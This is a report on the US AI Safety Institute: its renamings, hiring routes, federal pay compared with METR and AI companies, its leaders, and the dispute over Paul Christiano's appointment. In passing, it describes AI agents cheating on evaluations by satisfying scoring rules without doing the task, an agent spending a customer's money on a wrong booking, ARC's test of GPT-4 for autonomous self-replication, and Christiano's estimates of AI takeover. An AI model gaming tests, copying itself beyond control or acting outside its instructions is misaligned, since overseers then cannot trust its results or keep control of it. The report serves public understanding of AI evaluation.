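# Movement of alignment and evaluation researchers into and out of the US AI Safety Institute

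## The federal testing institute and the nonprofits that evaluate AI models

The US AI Safety Institute is the federal office that tests advanced AI models, chiefly for abilities that could help someone mount a cyberattack or make a biological or chemical weapon. The Biden administration created it in November 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) by October 2026. It has remained one office inside NIST, and this report calls it "the institute" under all three names.

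When the institute opened, few people knew how to test a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time. Many of them worked for the companies that built the models or for a handful of nonprofits. Paul Christiano, the institute's first head of AI safety, had founded one of these nonprofits, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), and started the project that became another, Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR). People have since moved in both directions between the institute and this small field.

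### Why a measurement agency tests AI

NIST's usual work is measurement. It provides official time, calibrates instruments, sells reference materials that laboratories use to check their equipment, and maintains the National Vulnerability Database, a public catalog of software flaws. MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government, describes NIST's purpose as promoting innovation and industrial competitiveness through "measurement science, standards, and technology". NIST is not a regulator. It had worked on AI before 2023, notably on the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use AI systems.

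The argument for a public testing body was that AI companies were evaluating their own models. TIME reported that Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, said at the first global AI Safety Summit in November 2023 that only the developers had so far tested new models for safety. Vice President Kamala Harris, in Britain for the same summit, announced the American institute and said it would "create rigorous standards to test the safety of AI models for public use". Britain announced its own institute a day later, and Japan followed in December.

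Choosing NIST made sense if a reliable method was missing, and officials at the time spoke as though it was. *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*, the Commerce Department's April 2024 release introducing Christiano, quotes NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, as saying the new leaders would help "establish the measurement science" behind safe and trustworthy AI. The Associated Press, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, compared the institute with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crashes cars, publishes the data and then prescribes national safety standards. The institute can run similar tests on AI models, but it has no power to keep a model off the market, which is a drawback of choosing NIST.

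Congress has also not written the institute into law. The Commerce Department created it partly to carry out the AI duties assigned by President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* dates to October 30, 2023. President Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office in January 2025, and the institute survived because the commerce secretary chose to keep it. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has called for making it a permanent unit of NIST, as MeriTalk reported in *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* in July 2026.

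The institute has been short of money throughout. An announcement in March 2024 promised it "up to $10 million". The Associated Press put the institute's allocation in 2026 at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, now the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). If both figures are right, the institute's funding in 2026 was no higher than the ceiling announced two years earlier.

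### Three names

Before the institute's first change of name, Axios reported in *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (May 29, 2025) that the new name would keep the word "safety". It cited two unnamed sources, one of whom had seen a draft press release that left the office's responsibilities largely intact. The following Tuesday, June 3, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced a different name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), a notice from the advocacy group ARI, recorded the announcement the next day.

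Official descriptions of what Lutnick had done differ slightly. In *NIST Announcements*, slides presented a week later, NIST's acting director, Craig Burkhardt (2025), called it a plan to "reform" the institute. NIST later wrote that Lutnick had "re-established" it. The office stayed in NIST and became industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing commercial AI systems. SSTI, a nonprofit that follows science and technology policy, reproduced the office's task list at the time. The list began with guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, followed by voluntary agreements with developers.

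The second change followed an executive order that Trump signed on September 29, 2026, published by the White House as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). The order, printed in full in the Hindustan Times article *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, directs agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in correspondence, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents. It exempts regulations, contracts and historical documents that agencies had already issued, so the institute's older reports still carry the name CAISI.

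The order is the nearest thing to an official text for the last renaming, but it doesn't name the institute. The National Security Agency only substituted words when it renamed its Artificial Intelligence Security Center the Super Intelligence Security Center, but the institute's title was also rearranged and gained the word "Advancing". The institute's name changed sometime in the two weeks after the order. NIST had retitled its general AI page *Super intelligence* by September 30, and the name CAISSI was in use by October 12, in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Four days later it appeared on federal guidance about AI agents that act outside their instructions, which the National Law Review described in *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

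The order gives "super intelligence" the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence, pending a proposal for a new definition that the president's science adviser had 60 days to submit. The term in these documents therefore does not refer to a system far beyond human ability, as it commonly does among AI researchers, and the subject of the institute's work is unchanged.

The institute's mandate shifted between 2024 and 2026, though its testing work changed less than its other duties. Christiano's job in 2024 was to design and run tests for "capabilities of national security concern". The current list of duties, on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still has the institute leading unclassified evaluations of national security risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The 2024 leadership also included Rob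 Reich, a Stanford political scientist whose task was to bring in civil society groups. The current list includes nothing like his role, but it does include assessing adversaries' AI systems and defending American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad.

### What an evaluation is

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. The tester chooses a set of tasks, runs the model on each under recorded conditions, and scores the results by a rule set beforehand. The tester can then compare the scores with those of other models, earlier versions of the same model, or people.

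Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies evaluations of AI agents (models that carry out a series of actions on their own), gave the Associated Press the example of a tester asking an agent to book a flight. The older method records a pass if the correct booking exists at the end. But the agent may have first bought the wrong ticket with the customer's money, an error that only someone who reads the full record of its steps will find. Kapoor's point was that no standard process yet exists for testing how safely agents act, even on simple tasks like this one.

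Tests for dangerous abilities have the same form with a different task. To measure hacking skill, for example, a tester can put a program with a known flaw on a closed network and record how often the model finds and exploits the flaw. A low score may mean that the model lacks the skill, or that the tester gave it poor tools, too little time or a badly worded instruction. A high score can also mislead, because an agent may find a shortcut that satisfies the scoring rule without doing the task, a problem the institute has discussed in a post on its research blog, *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*. Much therefore depends on the tester's experience, which is one reason the institute sought staff who had already done this work.

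No law requires a company to hand over a model, and the institute's access to unreleased commercial systems depends on voluntary agreements, which both the 2025 task list and the current one mention. Biden's executive order required developers of the largest models to report the results of any safety tests they ran themselves, according to TIME, but even that order did not make testing compulsory.

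The institute can test open-weight models without the developer's consent, because developers publish the trained parameters and anyone can download and run them. According to NIST, it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, in April 2026. It later assessed GLM-5.2, also open-weight, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released on June 16. By contrast, it can test a closed American model before release only if the company agrees.

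The agreements may also cover evaluators outside government. For example, the institute signed a cooperative research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit. Nonprofits were testing frontier models before the institute existed, and the best known of these efforts began at ARC.

### ARC, METR and the ideas around them

Christiano founded ARC after leaving OpenAI, where he had run the language model alignment team and helped pioneer reinforcement learning from human feedback. In that method, people compare pairs of a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and the first model is then trained to produce answers that the second rates highly. The technique became a standard part of building chatbots. ARC took up more theoretical questions about how to keep future systems in line with human interests, which is how the Commerce Department described its work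 when it hired him.

ARC also had an evaluation team, ARC Evals, which tested other organizations' models for dangerous abilities. This was third-party evaluation, meaning the tester is neither the developer nor the government. The work differed in kind from ARC's theoretical research, and in late 2023 the team separated from ARC and became a nonprofit called METR. The Commerce Department's release credits Christiano with launching the initiative "now housed at" METR. The evaluation group he had started was therefore already separate from ARC, which he had founded, by the time he joined the institute, and this matters for any question about his outside ties.

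Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend. This is hard because training rewards what people can measure, which may not be what they want. For example, a model trained to earn high ratings can learn to please the raters when it should correct them. Evaluation is separate work, since a tester can measure what a model does without knowing how to change it, but many researchers have done both.

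Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good. Its members have supported causes ranging from malaria prevention to farm animal welfare, and some prioritize preventing an AI catastrophe. Donors from that group have funded a good deal of alignment research.

Longtermism is the view that the long-term future of humanity should weigh heavily in present decisions. Its supporters argue that far more people may live in the future than are alive now, so even a small reduction in the risk of extinction could matter enormously. Critics reply that this reasoning relies on very uncertain estimates and can draw attention away from people in need today.

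Alignment research, effective altruism and longtermism are linked more by social ties than by logic. A researcher can work on alignment for ordinary engineering reasons, and an effective altruist may care only about global health. The difference became important in 2024, when the press reported that some NIST staff thought Christiano's links to effective altruism and longtermism could compromise the institute's objectivity.

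### The institute's heads

Raimondo named Elizabeth Kelly as the first director in February 2024. Kelly had advised Biden on economic policy and helped develop his AI executive order. Elham Tabassi, a NIST official, became chief technology officer and took charge of the technical programs, so policy and testing had separate leaders from the beginning. Kelly left in early 2025, around the time of that February's federal job cuts.

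It is unclear who ran the institute day to day over the following year. Burkhardt was in charge of NIST as a whole in June 2025, and his slides from that month list many new acting appointments across the agency, but none at the institute. The institute did not have a named director again until April 2026, when Collin Burns, who had worked at the AI company Anthropic, held the post for less than a week. Chris Fall, a science administrator who had held senior posts at the Department of Energy, replaced him and resigned in July.

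Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, then became acting head of the institute while remaining director of NIST. NIST (2026) had announced his confirmation as director on July 6. According to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026), he had already spent weeks looking at candidates for the permanent post. The Associated Press found that the post still had no permanent holder after the October renaming. By then Raman's authority over the institute was in some doubt, since two former officials told the AP anonymously that the White House had asked the institute's officials to report informally to one of its own offices.

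| Period | Head of the institute | Source |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 to early 2025 | Elizabeth Kelly, director | Official announcement, Commerce Department; press report, TIME |
| Early 2025 to April 2026 | Acting leadership, name unclear | No institute head among the appointments in Burkhardt's official slides of June 2025 |
| April 2026, less than a week | Collin Burns, director | Press reports, MeriTalk and Associated Press |
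| April to July 2026 | Chris Fall, director | Commerce spokesperson, quoted by MeriTalk |
| From July 2026 | Arvind Raman, acting director and head of NIST | Commerce spokesperson, quoted by Bennet; press report, Associated Press |

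## How the institute recruited its staff

Everyone who joined the institute, including the leadership team that Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced, needed a legal route into a federal job. The route determines who chooses the person, how long they may stay, how easily the government can end the appointment, and where they can come from. For example, one program lets a university lend a professor to the government for up to four years, but it doesn't cover AI companies.

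### Routes into a federal technical job

In ordinary competitive federal hiring, an agency publishes a vacancy, its personnel office scores and ranks the applicants with an advantage for military veterans, and a manager chooses from the highest group. The government aims to finish within 80 days, according to *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, a memo from the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal employment. New employees then serve a probationary period, usually of one year, during which the agency can dismiss them with few formalities. After that, they can appeal a dismissal. Anyone who first joined the government after February 2024 was therefore still on probation when the job cuts of February 2025 began.

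Biden's AI executive order led OPM to open two faster hiring routes. In December 2023 OPM let agencies fill certain AI jobs by direct hire, which waives some of the usual requirements so that agencies can fill critical vacancies sooner (Government Executive, 2024). It also allowed temporary appointments under Schedule A, a category of jobs outside the competitive system, for people who would help carry out the order. Agencies choose their own hires on both routes, but a temporary Schedule A appointee has no right to stay once the term ends. OPM (2024) counted more than 250 AI practitioners who joined the government, across all agencies, in the year to November 2024.

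The institute was still using direct hire in 2026, under a different administration. In a notice for technical staff on its Frontier Assessment team, CAISI cited "a severe shortage of candidates" in the occupation. It gave the same reason in its searches for agent security researchers and for a social scientist to manage partnerships with AI companies.

Under direct hire, the personnel office sends the hiring official every applicant who meets the minimum requirements, without ranking them or giving preference to veterans. Those requirements can still be awkward for a researcher, because the Frontier Assessment post is formally an IT specialist job. Applicants need a year of specialized experience, such as technical AI research or building software systems. A degree can't replace that year, but unpaid work counts toward it. The résumé may not exceed two pages, and applicants must certify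 that they did not use a language model to write their answers to four optional questions.

The Frontier Assessment job is less secure than an ordinary federal post used to be. Under the older rules, an employee on probation kept the job unless the agency acted to dismiss them. The Frontier Assessment notice sets a one-year trial period, and the employment ends unless the employee receives written certification that keeping them "advances the public interest". The agency can extend the appointment for up to four years without a new competition.

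Since February 2026 the Code of Federal Regulations has defined a "noncareer" position as one whose holder cannot expect to stay beyond the current presidential administration. The definition covers every post whose appointment the White House personnel office clears in advance.

#### Temporary assignment from another agency

An agency can also borrow an employee from another federal agency. The two agencies agree on the assignment, and the employee keeps their job at the home agency and any protection it carries.

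Conrad Stosz, the institute's head of policy, joined the White House Office of Management and Budget as a policy adviser in July 2022 and became its director of AI in March 2023. He came to the institute on a temporary assignment in April 2024 and announced on August 15 that he had moved permanently. MeriTalk, a news outlet that covers government technology, based its report on his LinkedIn post, in which he wrote that the assignment "has officially become a full-time gig".

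Conrad Stosz worked for the institute for about four months before he gave up his job at the White House budget office. MeriTalk described his move to NIST as permanent, but Stosz himself confirmed only that he had left the budget office, not what kind of appointment he took at NIST. At the budget office he had helped shape Executive Order 14110. Smith (2024) reported in *OMB’s Director of AI Conrad Stosz Moves to NIST to Lead Policy* that before the White House he had advised the secretary of defense on AI policy and worked for the House intelligence committee.

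#### Loans from universities and nonprofits

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets agencies borrow people from outside the federal government. According to OPM's *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, the agency and the lending organization arrange the loan in a written agreement with the employee and do not need OPM's approval. A loan can last two years and be extended for up to two more. The agreement should guarantee that the employee can return to the old job or a comparable one. This is the employee's main protection, because either side can end the loan at any time, with 30 days' notice where possible.

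The lending organization must have employed the person for at least 90 days in a career position, so a friendly nonprofit can't hire someone and immediately lend them out. Students working as research or teaching assistants are ineligible. A borrowed researcher can lead a project but can't appraise or discipline federal staff. OPM also tells agencies not to offer borrowed staff permanent appointments and not to use the program "to facilitate career changes". A borrowed professor is therefore not supposed to follow Stosz's path from a temporary assignment to a lasting job.

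The rules on which organizations may lend staff matter most for this field. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* allows loans of staff from universities, state and local governments, tribal governments and federally funded research centers, such as those MITRE runs, but not from commercial companies. Other nonprofits are eligible only if one of their principal functions is to provide research, advice or similar services to governments or to "universities concerned with public management", and the borrowing agency must certify that they qualify. A nonprofit like METR would therefore have to persuade NIST that it fits a definition written with public administration in mind.

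#### Fellowships, guest researchers and advisers

In December 2025, NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invited experts to work with the institute through federal hiring, guest researcher arrangements or collaborations with nonprofits. One of the institute's teams, Applied Systems, also takes part in the National Research Council's Research Associateship Program. People apply to the program through the National Academies in February and August.

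A NIST-wide program places university researchers in the agency's laboratories. NIST's *PREP Research Associate* (2026) is an example from its generative AI program, which is separate from the institute. The university must hold a NIST award before its staff can take part, and associates work under that award without becoming federal employees. They therefore gain experience of government testing but have no federal job protection.

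Agencies can appoint part-time advisers as special government employees, who perform temporary duties on no more than 130 days in any 365. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act also allows part-time and intermittent loans of staff, so an adviser with a university post could join by either route.

### Where the 2024 leaders came from

The institute's leadership in 2024 came mostly from inside government. The table lists the people the Commerce Department named in February and April of that year, plus Stosz, whose appointment became public in August.

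| Person | Role in 2024 | Previous employer | Sector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly | Director | White House National Economic Council | Federal government |
| Elham Tabassi | Chief technology officer | NIST | Federal government |
| Paul Christiano | Head of AI safety | Alignment Research Center | Nonprofit |
| Adam Russell | Chief vision officer | University of Southern California | University |
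| Mara Quintero Campbell | Acting chief operating officer and chief of staff | Economic Development Administration, Commerce Department | Federal government |
| Rob Reich | Senior adviser | Stanford University | University |
| Mark Latonero | Head of international engagement | White House Office of Science and Technology Policy | Federal government |
| Conrad Stosz | Head of policy | White House Office of Management and Budget | Federal government |

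Five of the eight came from federal agencies or the White House, two from universities, and one, Christiano, from ARC. Only Christiano had a background in nonprofit evaluation, and ARC's evaluation team had already become METR when he joined the institute. None of the eight came directly from an AI company or from an organization whose main work was testing models.

Some recruits had worked in other sectors earlier in their careers. Christiano had worked at OpenAI, and Stosz had spent more than six years in industry. Kelly had been a senior vice president at Capital One Investing, according to NIST's *Elizabeth Kelly* (2024). The table counts Russell as a university recruit, but Russell had also spent over a decade managing research programs at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and IARPA, its counterpart for the intelligence agencies, according to the Commerce Department.

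Three of the government recruits, Kelly, Stosz and Latonero, had worked on Biden's AI executive order. Latonero had helped lead work on it at the White House science office, and NIST's *Mark Latonero* (2022) records that he had also been a policy adviser at NIST and had worked on its AI Risk Management Framework. The institute could recruit people who had written federal AI policy more easily than people who had tested frontier models, since the policy writers were already in government and several of them knew one another's work.

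Reich was on public service leave from Stanford, which would fit a loan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, but the department didn't announce the legal form of his appointment or anyone else's. Some NIST staff had reportedly objected to Christiano's appointment. By November 2026 he was on the board of OpenAI, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

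### Technical staff below the leadership

No complete list of the institute's technical staff is known to be public. Author lists on its reports and researchers' own web pages can show where someone worked before, but they overrepresent people who publish or keep a page up to date. They therefore can't support an estimate of the share of staff who came from nonprofits, companies or universities. The two clearest arrivals from the field both took top positions: Christiano in 2024 and Collin Burns, formerly of Anthropic, in April 2026.

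The vacancy notices are better evidence of whom the institute wanted than of whom it hired. In December 2025 NIST's *Apply on USAJobs* advertised for a research scientist who could design sound evaluations of AI systems and find out where the systems fail in real use. The call for expressions of interest from the same month lists software engineers, AI researchers, cyber and biosecurity experts, and computational and structural biologists. Neither document, nor the 2026 notice for Frontier Assessment, lists alignment research as a desired skill. The institute was recruiting for evaluation, so an alignment researcher would have qualified through experience in machine learning or testing.

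The institute also hires only US citizens, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISI*, so a noncitizen who has spent years testing models at METR or an AI company can't take a staff job there. METR, which is in Berkeley, advertised that it could probably sponsor a visa for a foreign researcher. Most of the institute's work has to be done in person, in Washington or San Francisco.

When NIST updated the institute's careers page on September 30, 2026, it marked all six teams as not hiring, including those for cyber and for chemical and biological testing. The only opening still listed was the fellowship program in Applied Systems.

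### Federal pay and what METR and the companies offer

The top salary in the December 2025 notice was $195,200. A job-board copy of NIST's *AI Research Scientist, Applied Systems* (2026), posted in February, gives a maximum of $197,200. Both figures equal that year's pay for level IV of the Executive Schedule, the general ceiling on career federal salaries, so the institute could not simply raise its offer to win a candidate.

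METR has no such ceiling. The most often repeated figure for its maximum pay is about $503,000, which Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* credited to Business Insider in September 2026. The figure matches a job-board copy of METR's *Member of Technical Staff* (2026), posted in March. Another board's copy of a similar listing, *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, gives a lower range but allows "much higher" pay for exceptional researchers.

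METR's job pages, online by May 2024, show that salaries of this size were not new. They include separate listings for research scientists, research engineers and a technical post with a maximum salary of $555,000. On company salaries, Mint's *OpenAI will pay ₹3.7 crore to worry about a problem that may* reported the range for a researcher on OpenAI's Preparedness team, which works on preventing severe harms from AI. It too took the figure from Business Insider.

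| Employer and post | Date | Advertised annual pay | Kind of source |
|---|---|---|---|
| The institute, AI research scientist | December 2025 | $120,579 to $195,200 | Official notice |
| The institute, AI research scientist | February 2026 | $121,785 to $197,200 | Job-board copy |
| METR, research scientist | By May 2024 | $158,000 to $365,000 | METR's own page |
| METR, research engineer | By May 2024 | $180,000 to $420,000 | METR's own page |
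| METR, technical staff | March 2026 | $285,548 to $503,116 | Job-board copy |
| METR, technical staff, research | March 2026 | $250,000 to $450,000 base | Job-board copy |
| OpenAI, Preparedness researcher | May 2026 | $295,000 to $445,000 | Press report |

In 2024 a federal employer could match the bottom of METR's advertised pay range for scientists, but the top was far higher. By March 2026 METR's lower range started about $53,000 above the most the institute could offer for the research scientist post, and OpenAI's range started at about one and a half times the federal maximum.

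These are advertised ranges, so they don't show what any particular person earned before or after joining the institute. Pay also isn't the only thing that attracts evaluators, since METR has had trouble hiring enough of them even at these salaries. But the gap is large enough that a researcher would need some other reason to choose the institute, such as access to classified work or a wish to serve in government.

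Borrowing a researcher from another organization can sometimes avoid the pay ceiling. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, the government and the lending organization negotiate who pays the salary, and the government may pay all, part or none of it. A university could therefore keep paying a professor more than NIST could. A researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic would usually have to resign and accept a federal salary.

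## Paul Christiano's appointment and the reported objections of NIST staff

On April 16, 2024, the Commerce Department announced that Paul Christiano would be the institute's head of AI safety. The month before, the technology news site VentureBeat had reported that some NIST staff were threatening to resign over his expected appointment because of his ties to effective altruism and longtermism. The evidence for those threats comes from anonymous sources, and no resignation over the appointment is publicly known. The dispute touched on whether research on AI catastrophe was sound enough for a measurement agency to build on, a question members of Congress had raised with NIST in December 2023.

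### Christiano's career before 2024

Christiano studied mathematics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and finished a doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2017. His subject was learning theory, the mathematical study of how algorithms learn from data. He then joined OpenAI and eventually ran its language model alignment team. According to *Paul Christiano*, a page on the website of the evaluation nonprofit METR, he led the research for *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*. The paper was an early step toward reinforcement learning from human feedback.

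After leaving OpenAI, he founded ARC and, within it, the team that became METR, where he was a technical adviser and board member for a time. ARC helped test whether OpenAI's GPT-4 was capable of "autonomous replication", or copying itself and continuing to run without human help, and found the model "ineffective" at it. Ars Technica reported this in its article on his appointment, which NewsBlur carries in full and Slashdot excerpted in *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute*.

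VentureBeat described Christiano as known for his ties to effective altruism but did not list them. Filan (2021), introducing him on a podcast about AI risk, said that besides his job at ARC he was a research associate at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford center that studied threats to human survival. He also had roles at the time at Ought, a nonprofit AI lab, and Open Philanthropy, a large funder of effective altruist causes, and he wrote on forums popular with effective altruists. These ties show that he had worked with the movement's institutions for years, though not what he believed about it.

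### His estimates of catastrophic risk

Much of the press coverage of the appointment began with an estimate Christiano had given in April 2023 on the cryptocurrency podcast Bankless, in the episode *How to Solve AI Alignment with Paul Christiano* (2023). He said there was "something like a 10–20 percent chance of AI takeover" in which many or most people die. Including other ways things could go wrong, he put the overall chance of "doom" soon after AI systems reach human level at up to 50-50.

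The second figure assumes that human-level AI exists, and some news reports left that condition out of their opening lines. SiliconANGLE's *Five new members added to the US AI Safety Institute* (2024) introduced Christiano as having once predicted a 50% chance that AI development would end in doom, although it quoted his full sentence further down. Hoffman's *Why you need to listen to our conversation with Paul Christiano*, the podcast's announcement of the episode, gave the lower figure, describing it as a 10–20% chance of a catastrophic outcome.

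Christiano tried to clear up this kind of confusion in a post on LessWrong, a forum for discussing rationality and AI risk. In the post, he uses "powerful AI" to mean AI that could make human labor obsolete.

| Outcome | His estimate |
|---|---|
| AI systems take over | 22% |
| AI systems that humans built directly take over (part of the 22%) | 15% |
| Most humans die within 10 years of powerful AI, from any cause | 20% |
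| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within 10 years of powerful AI | 46% |

The outcomes overlap, so the percentages can't be added together. The 46% is the closest match to the podcast's "50-50", and most of it covers outcomes other than AI killing everyone. It includes futures in which AI systems govern a world where people still live. Christiano wrote that such a world "may not even be an objectively terrible future", though he thought it pretty bad on average because humanity would have lost control of its destiny. The 46% also includes disasters caused by other technologies after AI has sped up their development. His estimate of the chance that most people would die was less than half as large.

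Christiano told readers that the numbers were best guesses, not the output of a calibrated model. Only the 15% had much to do with his work, he wrote, and he "wouldn't recommend deferring" even to that. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute after Google fired her, mocked the post on X, writing that he had "pulled random numbers" and published them on "a cult forum". She and Christiano agreed that the numbers were not based on measurement. Whether a scientist should publish such guesses is a matter of judgment, but Christiano didn't present them as findings.

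### The 2023 dispute over a grant to RAND

The suspicion that Christiano faced in March 2024 had earlier been directed at an organization. On December 14, 2023, six leaders of the House Science Committee wrote to NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, about research grants that the new institute was planning. *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023), from Valerie Foushee's office, lists three Republican and three Democratic signers. They were the committee's chairman, Frank Lucas, its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, and the leaders of two subcommittees. One of the subcommittee leaders, Jay Obernolte, later wanted Congress to make the institute permanent, so hostility toward government testing can't explain the letter.

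Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* (2023) led with the lawmakers' complaint about procedure. They wanted to know how NIST would choose the recipients and oversee the money. They also criticized the field itself, writing that findings in AI safety research "are often self-referential" and lack the quality that comes from answering expert criticism, and that researchers disagreed over basic definitions. Developing good tests of AI trustworthiness "could itself take years", and the lawmakers did not want NIST to rush.

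The letter did not name the intended recipients. Politico reported in *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* that one of them was the RAND Corporation, a large policy research organization. Its sources were an AI researcher and an AI policy professional at a major technology company, both anonymous. The letter's footnotes provided some indirect support, since they cited a RAND report on AI and biological weapons as an example of work that had not gone through academic peer review.

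Heather Vaughan, Lucas's spokesperson, told Politico on the record that NIST personnel had informed committee staff on November 2 that they intended to make grants to two outside groups, without any apparent competition or public notice. The committee grew more concerned when NIST mentioned no such plan at a public listening session on November 17 or at a briefing for congressional staff on December 11. Vaughan would neither confirm nor deny that RAND was one of the two groups. A NIST spokesperson said the agency was exploring a competitive process and that "no determinations have been made". Another spokesperson, Jennifer Huergo, confirmed that NIST had received the letter, according to AIPressRoom. On December 19 NIST asked the public for advice on how to evaluate AI models, though it is unclear whether the letter prompted this.

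RAND was a sensitive choice because of its funding and its work on the executive order that gave NIST its AI duties. It had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy, which Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz finances, and Politico counted RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, among effective altruists. RAND staff had helped the White House with the order, but how much they helped is disputed. Senator Ted Cruz (2024), the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to RAND the following September that a RAND spokesperson had described the work as initial recommendations, while Politico had reported "substantial" written drafts, especially for the section on safety testing. If the anonymous sources were right about the grant, NIST was about to award it without competition to an organization that had helped with the order.

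The letter did not concern Christiano. But he had held a post at Open Philanthropy, which had donated to RAND, so anyone at NIST who had followed the RAND story had reason to scrutinize the appointment of another person with ties to the same funder.

### VentureBeat's report

VentureBeat reported in March 2024, before any announcement, that staff members and scientists had threatened to resign, citing "at least two sources with direct knowledge of the situation" who wished to remain anonymous. One source said that officials had rushed Christiano through the hiring process and that nobody had known until that day. VentureBeat also reported that the choice of Christiano "was said to come directly" from Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, and that employees feared his associations "could compromise the institute's objectivity and integrity".

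| Claim | Basis in VentureBeat's report | What became public later |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano was about to get an important post at the institute | Anonymous sources | The Commerce Department confirmed it on April 16 |
| NIST staff and scientists threatened to resign | At least two anonymous sources | No resignation or public threat that Ars Technica could find |
| Officials rushed the hiring and kept it quiet | One anonymous source | No confirmation |
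| Raimondo chose him herself | "Was said to", with no source given | She announced the appointment, along with four others |
| Staff feared for the institute's objectivity | No source given | No named NIST employee in VentureBeat's or Ars Technica's coverage |

The sources were right about the appointment, which suggests that they had some access to the department's plans, but they may have been wrong about the mood among the staff. Raimondo's role is also less certain than the April release suggests. A secretary announces many appointments made by others, and the release presented Christiano's appointment no differently from the chief of staff's.

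The largest gap in the reporting is the number of unhappy employees. VentureBeat gave no figure, and its story would be literally true if only two scientists had spoken of leaving. The headline, preserved in Kowatek's copy, *NIST staffers revolt against expected appointment of ‘effective altruist’ AI researcher*, was stronger. That copy also calls the post "crucial", while VentureBeat's own page has "crucial, though non-political", so the editors probably added the qualification after publication. Some readers asked at the time whether the sources worked at NIST at all, since the article credited them only with "direct knowledge". Others answered that a reporter might leave out a source's employer to protect the source, and the text is consistent with both readings.

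VentureBeat fairly clearly sympathized with the staff who objected. Its article said that many people considered effective altruism "cult-like" and mentioned the site's earlier reporting on a "widening web" of the movement's adherents in AI safety. It also included a defense of Christiano by Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists. Raimondo, Christiano and the institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, had not responded to requests for comment when the story appeared.

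At least two people who knew about the hire said that colleagues objected strongly to it, which is not enough evidence to call the reaction a "revolt."

### The announcement of April 16

The Commerce Department assigned Christiano to design and run tests of frontier models for capabilities of national security concern, and to advise on how to carry out such tests and how to make the models safer and more secure. The department did not mention the reported objections, effective altruism or his views on extinction.

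Christiano's authority was narrower than some of the coverage implied. Kelly was the director, although Slashdot reported in its headline that Christiano was running the institute. Elham Tabassi, who came from NIST, led the technical programs. Christiano could shape the tests and argue for their importance.

Ars Technica looked for public statements from NIST employees who were considering leaving and found none. The Commerce Department, which does not comment on staffing, neither confirmed nor denied the threatened resignations. This lack of public evidence counts only slightly against the story, since scientists who leave a federal laboratory seldom announce their reasons, and those who threaten to leave but stay have no reason to say so publicly.

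The department kept Christiano despite the story. In April 2026, however, it dropped another alignment researcher, Collin Burns, while he was still being processed for the director's job, Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*.

### Measurement and belief

VentureBeat described staff fears about objectivity. NIST's authority depends on methods that other laboratories can repeat with the same result. No AI takeover has ever occurred, so there are no past cases for calibrating a test of that danger. An unnamed policy professional told Politico that the people who study existential risk have "no benchmarks". Someone already convinced of the danger might choose tests that support that belief.

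Kaushik defended Christiano but told VentureBeat that he "totally" understood the scientists' apprehension. He said NIST had always done "methodical measurement research that is highly grounded" and that testing for hypothetical risks was "uncharted territory". He hoped Raimondo would reconsider if the appointment drove out NIST's best scientists.

The objection is strong against estimates like the ones on LessWrong but weaker against the tests in Christiano's job description. Whether a model can exploit a known software flaw can be checked, and testers who think the risk of doom is 1% or 50% should get the same score if they follow the same procedure. Their beliefs still influence which abilities they choose to test and how high a score they consider alarming. ARC's test of GPT-4 is a small piece of evidence for the defenders. ARC's founder worried a great deal about AI takeover, yet the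 organization reported that the model was bad at one of the abilities takeover would need.

The institute's later output leans the same way. It has evaluated particular models and written about agents that cheat on tests, an ordinary measurement problem. This is only partial evidence about Christiano, because much of that work dates from 2026, under another administration and with other staff, and his share in it is not public. He stayed connected at least for a while. *Paul Christiano*, a profile from the research training program MATS, describes him as a technical adviser to the institute under its name CAISI.

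### Present harms

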